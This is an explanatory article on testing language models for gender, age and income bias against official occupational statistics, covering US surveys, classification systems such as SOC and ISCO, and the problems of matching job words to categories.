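# Measuring gender, age and income bias in language models with occupational statistics

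## How job statistics are used to test language models

Researchers often test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for social bias by comparing what the models write about a job with official statistics on the people who do it. For each occupation, a government labour agency publishes the percentage of workers who are women (the female share), and usually their median earnings and median age, meaning the values that half the workers fall below. For example, researchers might have a model write many stories about a nurse, then compare the percentage of fictional nurses who are women with the female share of real nurses. Most of this work concerns gender, and much less of it covers earnings or age.

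Jobs became the standard subject of these tests partly because they determine pay and much of a person's status, and because employers have begun to use language models to sort job applications. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, distinguished two harms that stereotypes can cause. A stereotype such as "women do the caring" can do harm simply by spreading. It can also keep someone from getting a job, if software that reads applications uses gender to predict who suits the work.

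Researchers also chose occupations partly for convenience. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* calls occupational stereotypes "an ideal case study" because researchers can compare them with the actual make-up of each occupation. Few other stereotypes can be checked this way, since no agency publishes annual figures on, for example, how many stubborn people are women. The United States does publish the share of women in occupations such as carpentry every year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* also gives the median age in each occupation (42.2 for all workers in 2024).

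### How a model comes to link jobs with gender

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. Its developers run it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and gradually adjust it to improve its predictions. They don't give it a list of which jobs belong to whom, but if "she" follows "nurse" more often than "he" does in the training text, a model that predicts well will reproduce that pattern. The same applies to first names and any other details that tend to appear near the word.

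Text is an unreliable guide to how many men and women do a job, because people choose what to mention. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) tested whether writers mention a worker's gender mainly when it is unusual for the job, just as people will call a banana blue but seldom call one yellow. The researchers searched Reddit and Wikipedia for 37 occupation nouns preceded by "male" or "female" and found little sign of this pattern. On Reddit, the more women a job employed, the more often writers mentioned gender, whether male or female. The correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The study covered only these adjectives, and a model can also pick up gender from pronouns and names. Still, the result gives one reason why a model could learn its training text accurately and end up with gender proportions that match no workforce.

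A model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may answer a question with another question. Developers turn it into an assistant through later stages of training, called post-training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows these stages one at a time in OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released the model as it stood after each stage. The institute trained the base model first on about 2.1 million instructions paired with responses, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check.

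One general aim of post-training is to make models fairer, according to *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), but the ordering of demographic groups hardly changed in that paper's comparison. A result for a base model may still not hold for the assistant built on it. Many studies test only the finished assistant, so they cannot show which stage produced a skew.

### Five steps, from "nurse" to a score

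The OLMo 3 study follows the usual pattern closely enough to serve as the example.

Gadhia and colleagues started with the female share of each occupation in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages for 2025, which are based on a household survey.

The researchers then matched the occupation words, the everyday job titles that go into the prompts, to the official categories under which the Bureau counts people. "Nurse" was easy to match to "Registered nurses". "Entrepreneur" was harder, and they settled for "Managers, all other" as the closest category available.

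The third step is the probe, a prompt or measurement meant to reveal what the model associates with an occupation. The researchers told the model to think of someone who is a nurse and write a story of at most 300 words about that person's life, filling in missing details such as name and gender. The base model cannot follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a passage that broke off at "The nurse is" to continue. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, one story would prove little, so each stage of OLMo 3 wrote 160 nurse stories. These comprised 20 for every combination of two education levels and four settings of temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. This is an unstated-gender test because the prompt leaves the gender open. Gadhia and colleagues also ran a stated-gender test, in which the prompt specifies a man or a woman, to see how the two sets of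 stories differ.

The next step is to label the gender of each story's subject. Counting "he" and "she" is not enough, because 15.9% of the stories in the stated-gender test were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. The researchers instead had a second language model, Flan-T5, read each story and class its subject as male, female or neither. They checked its labels on the stated-gender stories, where the right answer was already known. Flan-T5 agreed with the prompt 90.5% of the time, picked the other gender in 5.5% of cases and gave no gender in the remaining 4%.

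The last step is to calculate the score, or gap, which is the model's percentage minus the reference percentage. Suppose, as an invented example, that the labeller classed 152 of the 160 nurses as women, or 95%. Data USA's *Registered nurses* gives the female share as 87.8% for 2024, so the gap would be about 7 points. Labelling errors matter for a gap of that size. When nearly every nurse in the stories is a woman, most errors will label women as men, so the true gap would probably be somewhat larger than 7 points.

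The reference can also be parity, an even split between women and men in every occupation, instead of the workforce. Against parity, the same 95% gives a gap of 45 points. A third possible reference is people's beliefs about who does the job.

### A yardstick and an explanation

In the nurse example, the test compares the model's percentage with the actual female share and reports the difference. Researchers can make this comparison without believing that a gap of zero is ideal. A model that matched the workforce exactly would reproduce a labour market in which very few carpenters are women. Gadhia and colleagues state that they treat the figures as a reference point, not a target, and Kirk and colleagues leave open whether models should reflect existing inequalities or correct for them. Much of the disagreement in this field over what counts as bias is about that choice, which the statistics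 cannot settle.

Job statistics can also help predict where a model goes wrong. Stewart and Mihalcea (2024), in *Whose wife is it anyway?*, tested the translation services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft on sentences about couples. In Spanish, "la abogada besó a su esposa" means that a lawyer kissed her wife, because "abogada" refers to a female lawyer. The services often translated "su esposa" as "his wife". Stewart and Mihalcea then collected the income, female share and median age for about 50 occupations (for "nurse", $69,754, 86.7% and 43.1 years). They used a regression to estimate how the chance of a correct translation changes with each figure when the other two stay fixed. The regression also controlled for the language, the translation service, the gender of the subject and the word for the partner. Accuracy on same-gender couples fell as each of the three figures rose.

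This test uses job statistics to help explain the model's mistakes, not as figures the model should match, since "his wife" is a mistake whatever lawyers earn. The regression gives only a rough idea of where mistakes are more common, because the female share of an occupation may be a proxy for something else. Stewart and Mihalcea suggest, for instance, that a word like "secretary" may be associated with phrases such as "her husband".

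The two uses also differ in how accurate the data must be. Stewart and Mihalcea applied American figures to sentences in French, Italian and Spanish, assuming that occupations would fall in much the same order in each country, which they concede is a strong assumption. American figures would be even less suitable as a yardstick for other countries, because if the female share of nurses in Italy differs from the American share by ten points, the measured gap is off by ten points as well.

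### From word embeddings to chat models

The comparison with labour data predates chatbots and developed with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) used ready-made embeddings built from 840 billion words and word fragments of web text. For 50 occupation words, they measured how much closer each was to female terms than to male ones. The correlation between these scores and the percentage of women in those occupations, taken from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2015 data, was 0.90. The result drew attention because it showed that a good deal of the gender make-up of the American workforce could be recovered from text alone.

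Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, ran a similar comparison on embeddings from Google News and got a correlation of about 0.71 (they report its square, 0.499). The two numbers are not directly comparable, since the text, word list and formula all differed. Garg and colleagues also compared embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990 with US census data. The relation held in every decade, though weakly in some, and even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were always closer to the male words.

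In a preprint of the same work, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used online workers' scores for how strongly people associate each job with men or women. When they put these scores and the real workforce shares into one regression, only the scores still predicted the embeddings. Embeddings therefore seem to follow what people believe about a job more closely than who does it, which bears on the choice of reference. The researchers acknowledge that the online workers may not have been typical Americans.

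In 2018 two papers with the same main title moved from measuring word associations to testing the behaviour of coreference systems, programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to. One of them, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), introduced the 720 Winogender sentences, which cover 60 occupations for which US employment figures exist. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she/he/they knew it was too late". The pronoun refers to the paramedic whichever form is used, and human readers agreed with the intended answer on 718 of the 720 sentences. The systems often changed their answer when the pronoun changed. How strongly a system favoured "she" or "he" for an occupation correlated with the share of women in that occupation, at 0.55 for a system built on hand-written rules and 0.31 for both a statistical and a neural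 one.

Those correlations are modest, but a correlation only measures whether two things rise together, so it can miss a large error in the percentages. For example, women were 38.5% of managers in the Bureau's figures and about 5% of managers in a large collection of web news that the systems drew on, but the systems matched no managers with female pronouns. This is called amplification, which means that the skew in the model is stronger than the skew in its data or in the workforce.

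Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, used the statistics more coarsely. Their WinoBias set has 3,160 sentences built from 40 occupations, and the female share only decides whether a job is labelled stereotypically male or female. The label is clear for "nurse", at 90%, but "salesperson", at 48%, counts as male and "editor", at 52%, counts as female, although they are only four points apart. Three systems scored on average 21.1 points higher (out of 100, on a standard accuracy measure called F1) when the pronoun matched the stereotype than when it went against it. Both teams warned that their sentences can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias.

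Newer systems have since replaced all of these, but much of the evidence on occupational bias dates from the embedding years, as Gadhia and colleagues point out, so older findings may not apply to current chatbots. The method has lasted. In 2021, Kirk and colleagues used it on text generators, having GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete sentences such as "The woman works as a" and comparing the jobs it supplied with US labour data. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes WinoBias as a foundational benchmark, while noting the limits of its fixed list of 40 jobs. *WinoPron* (2024) reworked the Winogender sentences, on the grounds that the original bias analysis covered only "he" and "she" and that the sentences treated "he", "him" and "his" as interchangeable.

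The test sentences also serve a different purpose with chat models. In 2018 the questions had right answers, and bias appeared as errors. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) gave large language models WinoBias sentences as multiple-choice questions, but kept only the ambiguous ones. In one of them a labourer eats more than a receptionist "as she is on a diet", and the options are the labourer, the receptionist and "unknown". The sentence does not settle who "she" is, so a model that picks the receptionist has assumed that the receptionist is a woman.

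## What the official figures on sex, earnings and age measure

Most of the studies described so far take their figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), usually from one household survey. Two other American surveys cover occupations. The three surveys differ in whom they include and how they define earnings, so the same occupation can have several official earnings figures. A researcher who overlooks this can mistake a difference between surveys for a bias in the model.

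### Three surveys

The usual source is the Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Census Bureau conducts for BLS by interviewing about 60,000 households a month. It covers civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons. Someone in the household describes each worker's main job and duties, and coders assign the description to a category in the official classification, which the next section explains.

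This is the only one of the surveys with ready-made tables of the female share, median earnings and median age for detailed occupations, which are narrow categories such as "Flight attendants" rather than broad ones such as "Transportation". The tables give annual averages of the monthly results.

The Census Bureau's American Community Survey reaches several million addresses a year. People describe their jobs in their own words, and the Bureau assigns the answers occupation codes. It publishes the number of men and women in each occupation and the earnings of each sex. Census Reporter's *Table B24123*, for example, lists the median earnings of women who work full-time all year, by detailed occupation. Researchers who want an occupation's median age from this survey generally have to calculate it from anonymised individual records.

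The larger sample makes local figures possible, but some are too imprecise to be useful. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Sex by Occupation and Median Earnings in the Past 12 Months* (2026), one median earnings estimate for law enforcement workers in Alaska is $116,250, with a margin of error of $47,052. The Bureau's *Sex by Occupation for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026) estimates that one small area has 497 people in the category "Nurses, all other", with a margin of error of 582.

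The third source is the employer survey, officially called Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics. BLS asks employers how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them. The survey includes part-time employees but leaves out the self-employed, and someone with two jobs counts twice. Employers don't report their workers' sex or age, so the survey can supply only the earnings figure.

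### Current values for five occupations

The figures below are the 2025 annual averages from the CPS. They come from BLS's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, which also has tables on hundreds of occupations.

| Official category | People employed | Female share | Median weekly earnings (full-time) | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pilots and flight engineers | 201,000 | 7.0% | $2,124 | 46.1 |
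| Driver/sales workers and truck drivers | 3,583,000 | 7.7% | $1,055 | 46.4 |
| Stockers and order fillers | 1,696,000 | 35.7% | $743 | 33.7 |
| Bus drivers, school | 210,000 | 51.8% | $925 | 55.9 |
| Flight attendants | 129,000 | 74.1% | $1,247 | 44.7 |

Pilots and truck drivers have almost the same female share and age, but pilots earn twice as much. A test that uses only the female share would treat the two jobs as interchangeable. Registered nurses and carpenters, the two stock examples in this field, differ widely in female share (87.3% and 3.1% in 2025) but little in median age (42.3 and 41.5).

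### How the definition of earnings changes the number

The earnings column covers only full-time employees. According to BLS's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), there were 121.5 million of them in 2025, with median earnings of $1,204 a week. The female share and median age cover all 163.5 million people in work, so the earnings column leaves out about a quarter of the workers included in the other two.

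The missing quarter consists of people who work fewer than 35 hours a week and of the self-employed. According to FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the earnings series excludes even self-employed people who have incorporated their business. Excluding these groups changes the mix of men and women in some occupations. Women were 74.1% of all flight attendants in 2025, but BLS counted only 42,000 women among the 65,000 who were full-time employees, or 65%. Among school bus drivers, the same restriction lowers the female share from 51.8% to about 46%.

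The median age and median earnings of cashiers describe different groups of people. The median age, 26.1, covers all cashiers, a quarter of whom were teenagers. The Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026) gives median weekly earnings of $617 for women and $694 for men, but only for full-time cashiers, which presumably excludes many of the teenagers because they work part-time.

"Weekly earnings" is also a less precise measure than it sounds. According to FRED's *Employed full time*, people may report their pay by the hour, week, month or year, whichever is easiest, and survey staff convert it to a weekly amount. People are asked for their "usual" pay and decide for themselves what that means. Interviewers define "usual" (more than half the weeks worked in the past four or five months) only for people who ask.

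The CPS median of $1,204 a week comes to about $62,600 a year. The employer survey's median for May 2025 was lower, at $50,980, according to Wagedex (2026), a website that compiles official pay data. Wagedex attributes the difference mainly to part-time jobs, which the CPS median leaves out and which tend to pay less per hour. A model's estimate of $55,000 a year for a typical American worker would be too low by the CPS figure and too high by the employer survey's.

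The employer survey's annual figure is an hourly rate multiplied by 2,080 hours (40 hours a week for 52 weeks), even for jobs that offer 15 hours a week, so it does not measure what people actually earn in a year. The American Community Survey comes closer, since people report what they earned over the past 12 months. Some of its tables cover everyone with any earnings, so people who worked only part of the year lower the median. Others, like the one on women's pay by occupation, cover only full-time, year-round workers.

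High earners raise the mean more than the median. In the employer survey, the mean was $69,770 in May 2025, more than a third above the median. To protect privacy, agencies often cap very large incomes in the individual records they release. The cap lowers the mean, but it does not change the median unless at least half the people in the occupation earn more than the cap. "Average salary" can refer to either number, so researchers who ask a model for it should specify the mean or the median.

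### Sex as two categories

The tables sort workers into men and women only, so the two shares always add up to 100%. In a model's stories the shares can add up to less, because some stories have a nonbinary subject and others leave the person's gender unclear. Gadhia and colleagues therefore let their labeller answer "neither". There is no official figure to compare those stories with.

How researchers treat stories about people who are neither women nor men, or whose gender isn't stated, can change the direction of the bias they measure. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about nurses, with 80 women, 10 men and 10 people of neither or no stated gender. Women are 80% of all the subjects, 7 points below the official 87.3%. If the researchers drop the last 10 stories because they have no counterpart in the statistics, women become 89% of the rest, and the model seems to have slightly too many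 female nurses.

### Small occupations

BLS withholds the female share, median earnings and median age when the relevant group has fewer than 50,000 workers. This removes several jobs that a researcher might want to include. In 2025 the tables had no female share for economists (34,000 people), mathematicians (8,000) or dancers and choreographers (18,000). Judges and other judicial workers, at 57,000, were just above the threshold.

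An occupation can also cross the threshold for publishing a median from one year to the next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 57,000 actors in 2024, with a median age of 38.3. In 2025 it estimated 43,000 and gave no median age. Researchers matching job words to categories then have to drop the word, use an older year or merge the category with others.

Figures just above the threshold are still rough. If the 60,000 households contain about 75,000 workers, each worker in the sample represents about 2,200 people in the workforce, and the figures for the 57,000 judges are based on fewer than 30 interviews a month. The Census Bureau interviews the same households in several months, so a year of data adds less information than the same number of interviews with different people would.

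As a result, the tables contain some odd figures. In 2025 they list women as 0.0% of 121,000 bricklayers and other masons and 100.0% of 113,000 skincare specialists, neither of which can be literally true. The median age of occupational health and safety specialists and technicians fell from 46.9 in 2024 to 39.7 in 2025, though an occupation's median age rarely falls by seven years in one year.

BLS estimated that 108,000 people in total worked as stationary engineers and boiler operators, but that 116,000 people were full-time employees in that occupation. The full-time estimate can exceed the total because interviewers ask only about a quarter of the sample about earnings each month, so the full-time estimate is based on a smaller sample.

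None of this matters much for large categories such as nurses or truck drivers. But in an occupation with 60,000 or 100,000 workers, a gap of a few points between model and workforce may come entirely from error in the official figure. Studies that treat the official percentage as exact will overstate how precisely they have measured the model.

### The missing October

The 2025 annual figures are averages of 11 months, because the federal government shut down that autumn and BLS collected no CPS data for October. BLS warns that they are "not strictly comparable" with other years. The quarterly series that FRED carries has no value for the fourth quarter of 2025.

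The missing October data affects Gadhia and colleagues, who used the 2025 averages, but probably not by much. Even if the female share of an occupation in October had been five points away from its level in the other months, which would be an unusually large swing, including October would have moved the annual average by less than half a point. The small number of interviews behind many categories is a bigger source of error.

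### What one figure per occupation cannot show

The female share, median earnings and median age each describe an occupation as a whole, but a stated-gender test needs figures for the women in that occupation.

Median weekly pay for truck drivers, $1,055, is close to the median for men, $1,076, because nearly all truck drivers are men. Women in the same category earned $795, so a model that gave a female truck driver $1,055 would match the occupation's median but overstate the typical woman's pay by $260. The pay gap between women and men also varies a lot by occupation. Female medical and health services managers earned 77% of what their male colleagues did, according to IWPR, while women who pack goods by hand earned slightly more than men, at $724 against $707.

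BLS publishes these separate medians for detailed occupations, but they are often missing because the 50,000 threshold applies to each sex separately. For example, the earnings table has a median for flight attendants as a whole but none for the women, who are most of the occupation.

The published tables are less helpful for age. For each detailed occupation, one table gives the number of men and women and another gives the number of people in each age band, but neither breaks down age by sex. The BLS tables that combine occupation, age and sex use broad occupational groups, such as all management and professional work together.

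Even in broad occupational groups, a single median age can hide a difference between women and men. In 2024 women made up 54% of people in legal occupations, and the median age was 45.8. The BLS analysis by age shows that 1.4% of employed women aged 25 to 34 had a legal job, against 0.7% of men. Among workers aged 65 and over, it was 1.4% of women and 2.3% of men. The younger legal workers were therefore mostly women and the oldest mostly men. A model that described female legal workers as younger than male ones would be right about the group as a whole, but the female share and the median age are not enough to show that. This matters for studies of whether models portray women as too young, such as the *Nature* study described in the section on age.

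The CPS files behind the tables record each person's age, sex and occupation, so a researcher could use them to calculate the median age of female nurses and of male nurses separately. IPUMS, a project that prepares census and survey records for researchers, distributes the files in a consistent form. *Occupations by gender*, from the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM), uses them with an occupation code that IPUMS has harmonised so that categories stay comparable over about fifty years.

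The sample size limits this too. By the rough arithmetic above, a month's sample would include around 200 of the roughly 450,000 male nurses, enough for a usable median age. It would include only about 17 of the roughly 37,000 female carpenters, so researchers would have to pool several years of data to estimate their median age, and the result would not describe any particular year.

### Old figures and foreign ones

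An occupation's female share usually changes slowly, but over decades a mostly male occupation can become mostly female. Men held 95% of legal jobs in 1968 and 45% in 2024, by AIBM's count of workers aged 25 to 54. The trend can also change direction, as it did in computing and mathematical jobs, where the male share fell from 77% in 1968 to 65% in 1992, then rose to 74% in 2024.

The figures can also change within a few years. In the 2018 WinoBias set, "editor" barely counted as a female job, at 52% women. BLS put the share at 63.2% in 2025, although some of the rise may be sampling error because there are only 113,000 editors. Shares for broader categories are steadier. Women were 40.0% of people in management occupations in 2019, according to BLS's *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, and about 42% in 2024.

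Earnings go out of date much faster. The full-time median was $917 a week in 2019, according to BLS's *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers*, and it rose by 31% over the next six years. A current model's salary estimates would therefore look too high for nearly everyone if they were checked against 2019 figures. The correct year to use is harder to determine, because the salaries in a model's training text come from many years. Comparing how occupations rank by pay, rather than the dollar amounts, avoids most of this difficulty.

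Researchers also rely on the order of occupations when they apply American figures to other countries, as Stewart and Mihalcea did for their French, Italian and Spanish sentences. This is reasonable for many jobs, since nurses are mostly women and carpenters mostly men almost everywhere.

Medicine is a clear exception, with women making up roughly three in four doctors in Latvia and Estonia but fewer than one in four in Japan. The American figure is in between, at 41.7% for physicians other than surgeons, radiologists and emergency doctors. Among American occupations, the Baltic share is close to that of flight attendants, and the Japanese share to that of security guards. A Japanese model that nearly always described doctors as men could roughly match the Japanese workforce and still look heavily biased when measured against American figures.

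France, Italy and Spain are nearer the middle of that range, so the assumption probably did less harm in Stewart and Mihalcea's regression than it would in a study of Japanese or Latvian. Spanish poses a further problem because it is an official language in about twenty countries. A prompt in Spanish doesn't specify which country's workforce the model should describe, so the researcher has to choose a country before comparing the output with an official figure.

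## How official classifications divide up occupations

The CPS tables have a row for registered nurses but none for school nurses or ward sisters. The row headings come from an occupational classification, an official system that sorts every job into numbered categories at several levels of detail. The classification groups jobs by the work people do, so different titles can share a category. For example, the American system classifies both bank branch managers and city treasurers as financial managers.

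Researchers who test a model against official figures depend on how statisticians divide up occupations, which varies by country.

### From healthcare to general dentists

The United States uses the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, has the final say over it. OMB's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System* (2017), the notice that announced the current version, requires all federal agencies that publish occupational statistics to use the SOC. The 2018 version groups 867 detailed occupations into 459 broad occupations, 98 minor groups and 23 major groups, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification*.

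Lightcast's *Standard Occupation Classification*, a guide from a company that sells labour market data, uses dentists to show the classification's four levels. Major group 29-0000 covers healthcare practitioners and technical staff. Within it, 29-1000 covers people who diagnose and treat patients, and 29-1020 covers all dentists. The most detailed code, 29-1021, covers only general dentists, since orthodontists and oral surgeons have their own codes.

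Each detailed occupation also has a written definition, which settles borderline cases. For instance, OMB (2017) excludes people who run medical records departments from "Administrative services managers" and counts them as medical and health services managers.

### The Census Bureau's shorter list

Household surveys can't support 867 categories because the samples are too small and people often describe their jobs too loosely (an orthodontist may just say "dentist"). The Census Bureau therefore codes the answers to a shorter list of about 570 occupations, each corresponding to one SOC occupation or to several combined. For example, all dentists share a single Census code, which matches the broad SOC occupation 29-1020.

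The category "Driver/sales workers and truck drivers", from the table in the previous section, combines three detailed SOC occupations. It includes long-haul truckers, drivers of light delivery trucks, and people who drive a route selling or delivering goods, including takeaway food. The official female share of 7.7% therefore covers pizza delivery drivers as well as truckers.

The employer survey uses the SOC more directly and publishes pay for more than 800 occupations. It reports separate earnings for heavy and light truck drivers, but the CPS tables don't report separate female shares for them. Anyone who combines the two sources has to give the same female share to several occupations with different pay. A regression on the combined data would then treat one survey estimate as two or three independent ones.

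### Four systems and one nurse

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, maintains the International Standard Classification of Occupations, whose current version is ISCO-08. *Revision of the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08)* (Badre, 2022) describes the classification as a basis for comparing countries and a model for national systems. The United Kingdom's system, also called the SOC, follows ISCO closely. Germany's is the Klassifikation der Berufe (KldB).

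| System | Number of categories, broadest level to finest | Where qualified nurses go |
|---|---|---|
| US SOC 2018 | 23, 98, 459, 867 | Mostly "Registered nurses", with separate codes for nurse practitioners, nurse midwives and nurse anaesthetists |
| ISCO-08 | 10, 43, 130, 436 | "Nursing professionals" or "Nursing associate professionals", with midwives separate |
| UK SOC 2020 | 9, 26, 104, 412 | Seven categories, including midwifery, children's and mental health nurses |
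| German KldB 2010, as revised in 2020 | 10, 37, 144, 700, 1,300 | General and specialist nursing, with care of the elderly in a different main group |

The systems classify nurses differently because they use different criteria. The American system groups occupations by task, and BLS's *2018 SOC System* states that it does not separate them by education or certification. ISCO-08 also considers skill level, so it puts nursing professionals in one major group and nursing associate professionals in another. A country that trains most of its nurses outside universities may count many of them in the second group. The fifth digit of the German codes shows how demanding the work is, from helper to expert.

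British statistics divide nurses into seven categories, each with its own female share. Anyone comparing the nurses in a model's output with the British workforce has to choose one of these shares or combine them. The choice matters because men are much more common in mental health nursing than in children's nursing. Combining all seven is closest to what most people mean by "nurse", but it includes midwives, whom the American figure for registered nurses leaves out. If the gap between model and workforce is a percentage point or two larger in one country than in the other, the difference could therefore come from the categories.

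German adds another difficulty because most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. The KldB names many categories neutrally, as "Berufe in..." (occupations in...), though it lists doctors as "Ärzte/Ärztinnen". Both forms fit in a row heading, but a prompt usually needs one or the other. "Ärztin" refers only to a woman, while "Arzt" can mean a male doctor or a doctor of either sex. A prompt about an "Arzt" therefore doesn't quite leave gender unstated, and if the model makes the doctor a man, it may be following the grammar. "Krankenschwester", the traditional word for a nurse, refers only to women.

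### Too coarse and too fine

Broad categories can hide a strong skew because they average very different jobs. The American minor group for air transportation contains both pilots and flight attendants. In 2025, women were 7.0% of the 201,000 pilots and 74.1% of the 129,000 flight attendants, or 33% of the two occupations combined.

If a model made every pilot a man and every flight attendant a woman, and wrote about the two occupations in proportion to their numbers, 39% of its characters would be women. That share would be only 6 points too high for the combined group, but the model's share of women would be 7 points too low for pilots and 26 points too high for flight attendants.

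ISCO-08 puts pilots and flight attendants in different major groups, classing pilots as technicians and flight attendants as service workers. But many international comparisons use its 43 sub-major groups, which put doctors, dentists and professional nurses together as health professionals. A researcher using these groups could not detect a model that made all doctors men and all nurses women, as long as the overall share of women was about right. The grouping would also blur the difference between Japan and Latvia in the share of doctors who are women, since nurses are mostly women in both countries.

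Finer categories separate such jobs, but more of these categories have fewer than 50,000 workers, the minimum for BLS to publish a female share. The household tables have no separate row for orthodontists.

How finely a researcher can divide occupations depends on the source of the figures as well as on the classification. Germany can publish counts for very narrow occupations because employers register their staff with the social insurance system, which gives a nearly complete count of employees. However, this source leaves out the self-employed and career civil servants.

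The Census Bureau's occupation list is probably the best compromise for most American tests. It is detailed enough to separate pilots from flight attendants, and BLS publishes gender, age and income figures at that level. Where the numbers are too small, researchers can merge closely related categories that have similar female shares.

### Which jobs get tested

Studies of language models rarely use a whole classification. WinoBias has 40 occupations, and a study of the text used to train models covered 220. Another study matched 867 occupations from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by meaning. The SOC also has 867 detailed occupations, but a list built from a dictionary may not divide up work the same way. National lists range from 235 occupations for France to 3,325 for the United Kingdom.

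The British list has 3,325 job titles, but the UK system has only 412 categories at its most detailed level, so many titles must share a category and its official female share. The list can show whether a model treats two similar titles differently, but it doesn't provide 3,325 independent comparisons with the workforce.

The length of the occupation list also changes what an average score means, because most studies count each occupation equally. Registered nurses are about 2% of American workers, but "nurse" is 2.5% of a 40-job list and only 0.1% of a list of 867. On the longer list, a model could be badly wrong about nurses, truck drivers and cashiers with little effect on its average score.

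The SOC divides factory work much more finely than office work, although the employer survey counted 18.5 million office and administrative workers in May 2023 and only 8.8 million production workers. Factory jobs are mostly male and office jobs mostly female. An unweighted average over all detailed occupations therefore gives a lot of weight to small, mostly male factory trades. Weighting each occupation by its employment corrects for this, but a few very large occupations then dominate the result. It seems sensible to report both averages.

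A short list has a different weakness, because researchers chose its jobs. A list of clearly male and clearly female occupations is good for testing whether a model has learned the stereotypes, but less useful for estimating how far the model's associations differ from the workforce as a whole, because many people work in jobs that are neither.

Some jobs have no official category. Direct support professionals help people with disabilities to live at home, find work and take part in their communities. In a joint letter with two other organisations, NADSP (2026), their professional association, complained that the statistics count these workers inconsistently under several categories. A researcher who asked a model to write about a direct support professional would have to use the female share, earnings and age figures for a similar occupation.

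### Revisions and linking tables

Statisticians revise the classifications as work changes. OMB (2009), the notice on the previous American version, planned a revision for 2018 and one every ten years after that. Agencies then take time to adopt the new codes. The CPS switched in January 2020, and according to Lightcast, the employer survey's earnings data switched in 2022. For a while, a researcher could find female shares under the new codes and earnings under the old ones.

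Agencies link versions of a classification with tables, usually called crosswalks, that list the new code or codes for each old one. BLS also has files showing how each detailed occupation changed in 2018 and which 2010 codes disappeared. Many occupations carry over directly, but matching is harder when one category is split into several or several are merged into one.

Until 2019 the CPS tables had one category for doctors, "Physicians and surgeons". Since 2020 they have listed surgeons, radiologists, emergency physicians and all other physicians separately. The 41.7% quoted earlier covers only "all other physicians", so a researcher who compares it with a 2019 figure is comparing two different groups.

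Converting new codes to old ones is fairly easy, because the researcher can add up the men and women in the four new categories. The main obstacle is that any category under the 50,000 threshold has no published share. Converting old codes to new ones requires information that isn't in the linking table.

In a hypothetical example, an old category of 100,000 doctors, 40% of them women, is split into 80,000 physicians and 20,000 surgeons. If 25% of the surgeons are women, about 44% of the physicians must be. Assigning 40% to both new categories would therefore understate the share of women among physicians by about 4 points and overstate it among surgeons by 15. These errors would be in the statistics before any model was tested.

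Tables that link different countries' classifications have the same weakness. A table can match the American "Registered nurses" to ISCO's "Nursing professionals" even if the two categories don't cover the same people.

### The next versions

The next version of the US Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is due in 2028. In June 2024, the Office of Management and Budget asked for comments on questions including whether to add occupations for care workers and whether to change the category for public safety telecommunicators, who answer emergency calls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* schedules the final structure for 2027 but gives no date for the second round of comments that has to come first. In an August 2026 letter, the National Alliance for Direct Support Professionals still treated the revision as unfinished.

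In September 2026, a Senate committee advanced the *Recognizing the Role of Direct Support Professionals Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would require the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to consider giving these workers their own occupational code, and to explain its decision to Congress if it chose not to. Even if they get a code in 2028, statistics on them will take longer to appear.

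The ILO has revised ISCO, the international classification, about every 20 years since 1968. An international conference of labour statisticians backed a new revision in 2018, and a working group began meeting in 2021. The aim is to finish in time for the national censuses held around 2030 (Badre, 2023, *Overview of the progress of work in revising ISCO-08*).

ISCO-08 was still in use in March 2026, when JILPT's *データブック国際労働比較2026* (2026), a Japanese databook of international labour statistics, used its ten major groups. In May, *Official Statistics in the AI Era* (2026), a conference paper, proposed ways to update the classification for jobs that generative AI is changing. Cross-country tests of language models will therefore rely for some years on categories that statisticians adopted in December 2007.

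## Matching everyday job words to official categories

Once researchers have the official figures and the classification, they must decide which official category each occupation word belongs to. This takes a few seconds for "dentist" or "carpenter", but for "cleaner" the choice of category can change the reference figure by as much as 60 points.

Researchers usually look up a job word in the classification's index, which lists example job titles for each category, and then check the category's written definition. If several categories fit, they can pick one, merge them or use a broader group that contains them all. If none fits, they can use a stand-in category or drop the word. They then copy the female share, median earnings and median age, which should all describe the same category.

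A job title alone often doesn't determine the official category. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) reports that the average job title appeared under 20.8 different codes in US employer filings that give both a title and an official code. Human coders often disagree, and the same title can cover different kinds of work.

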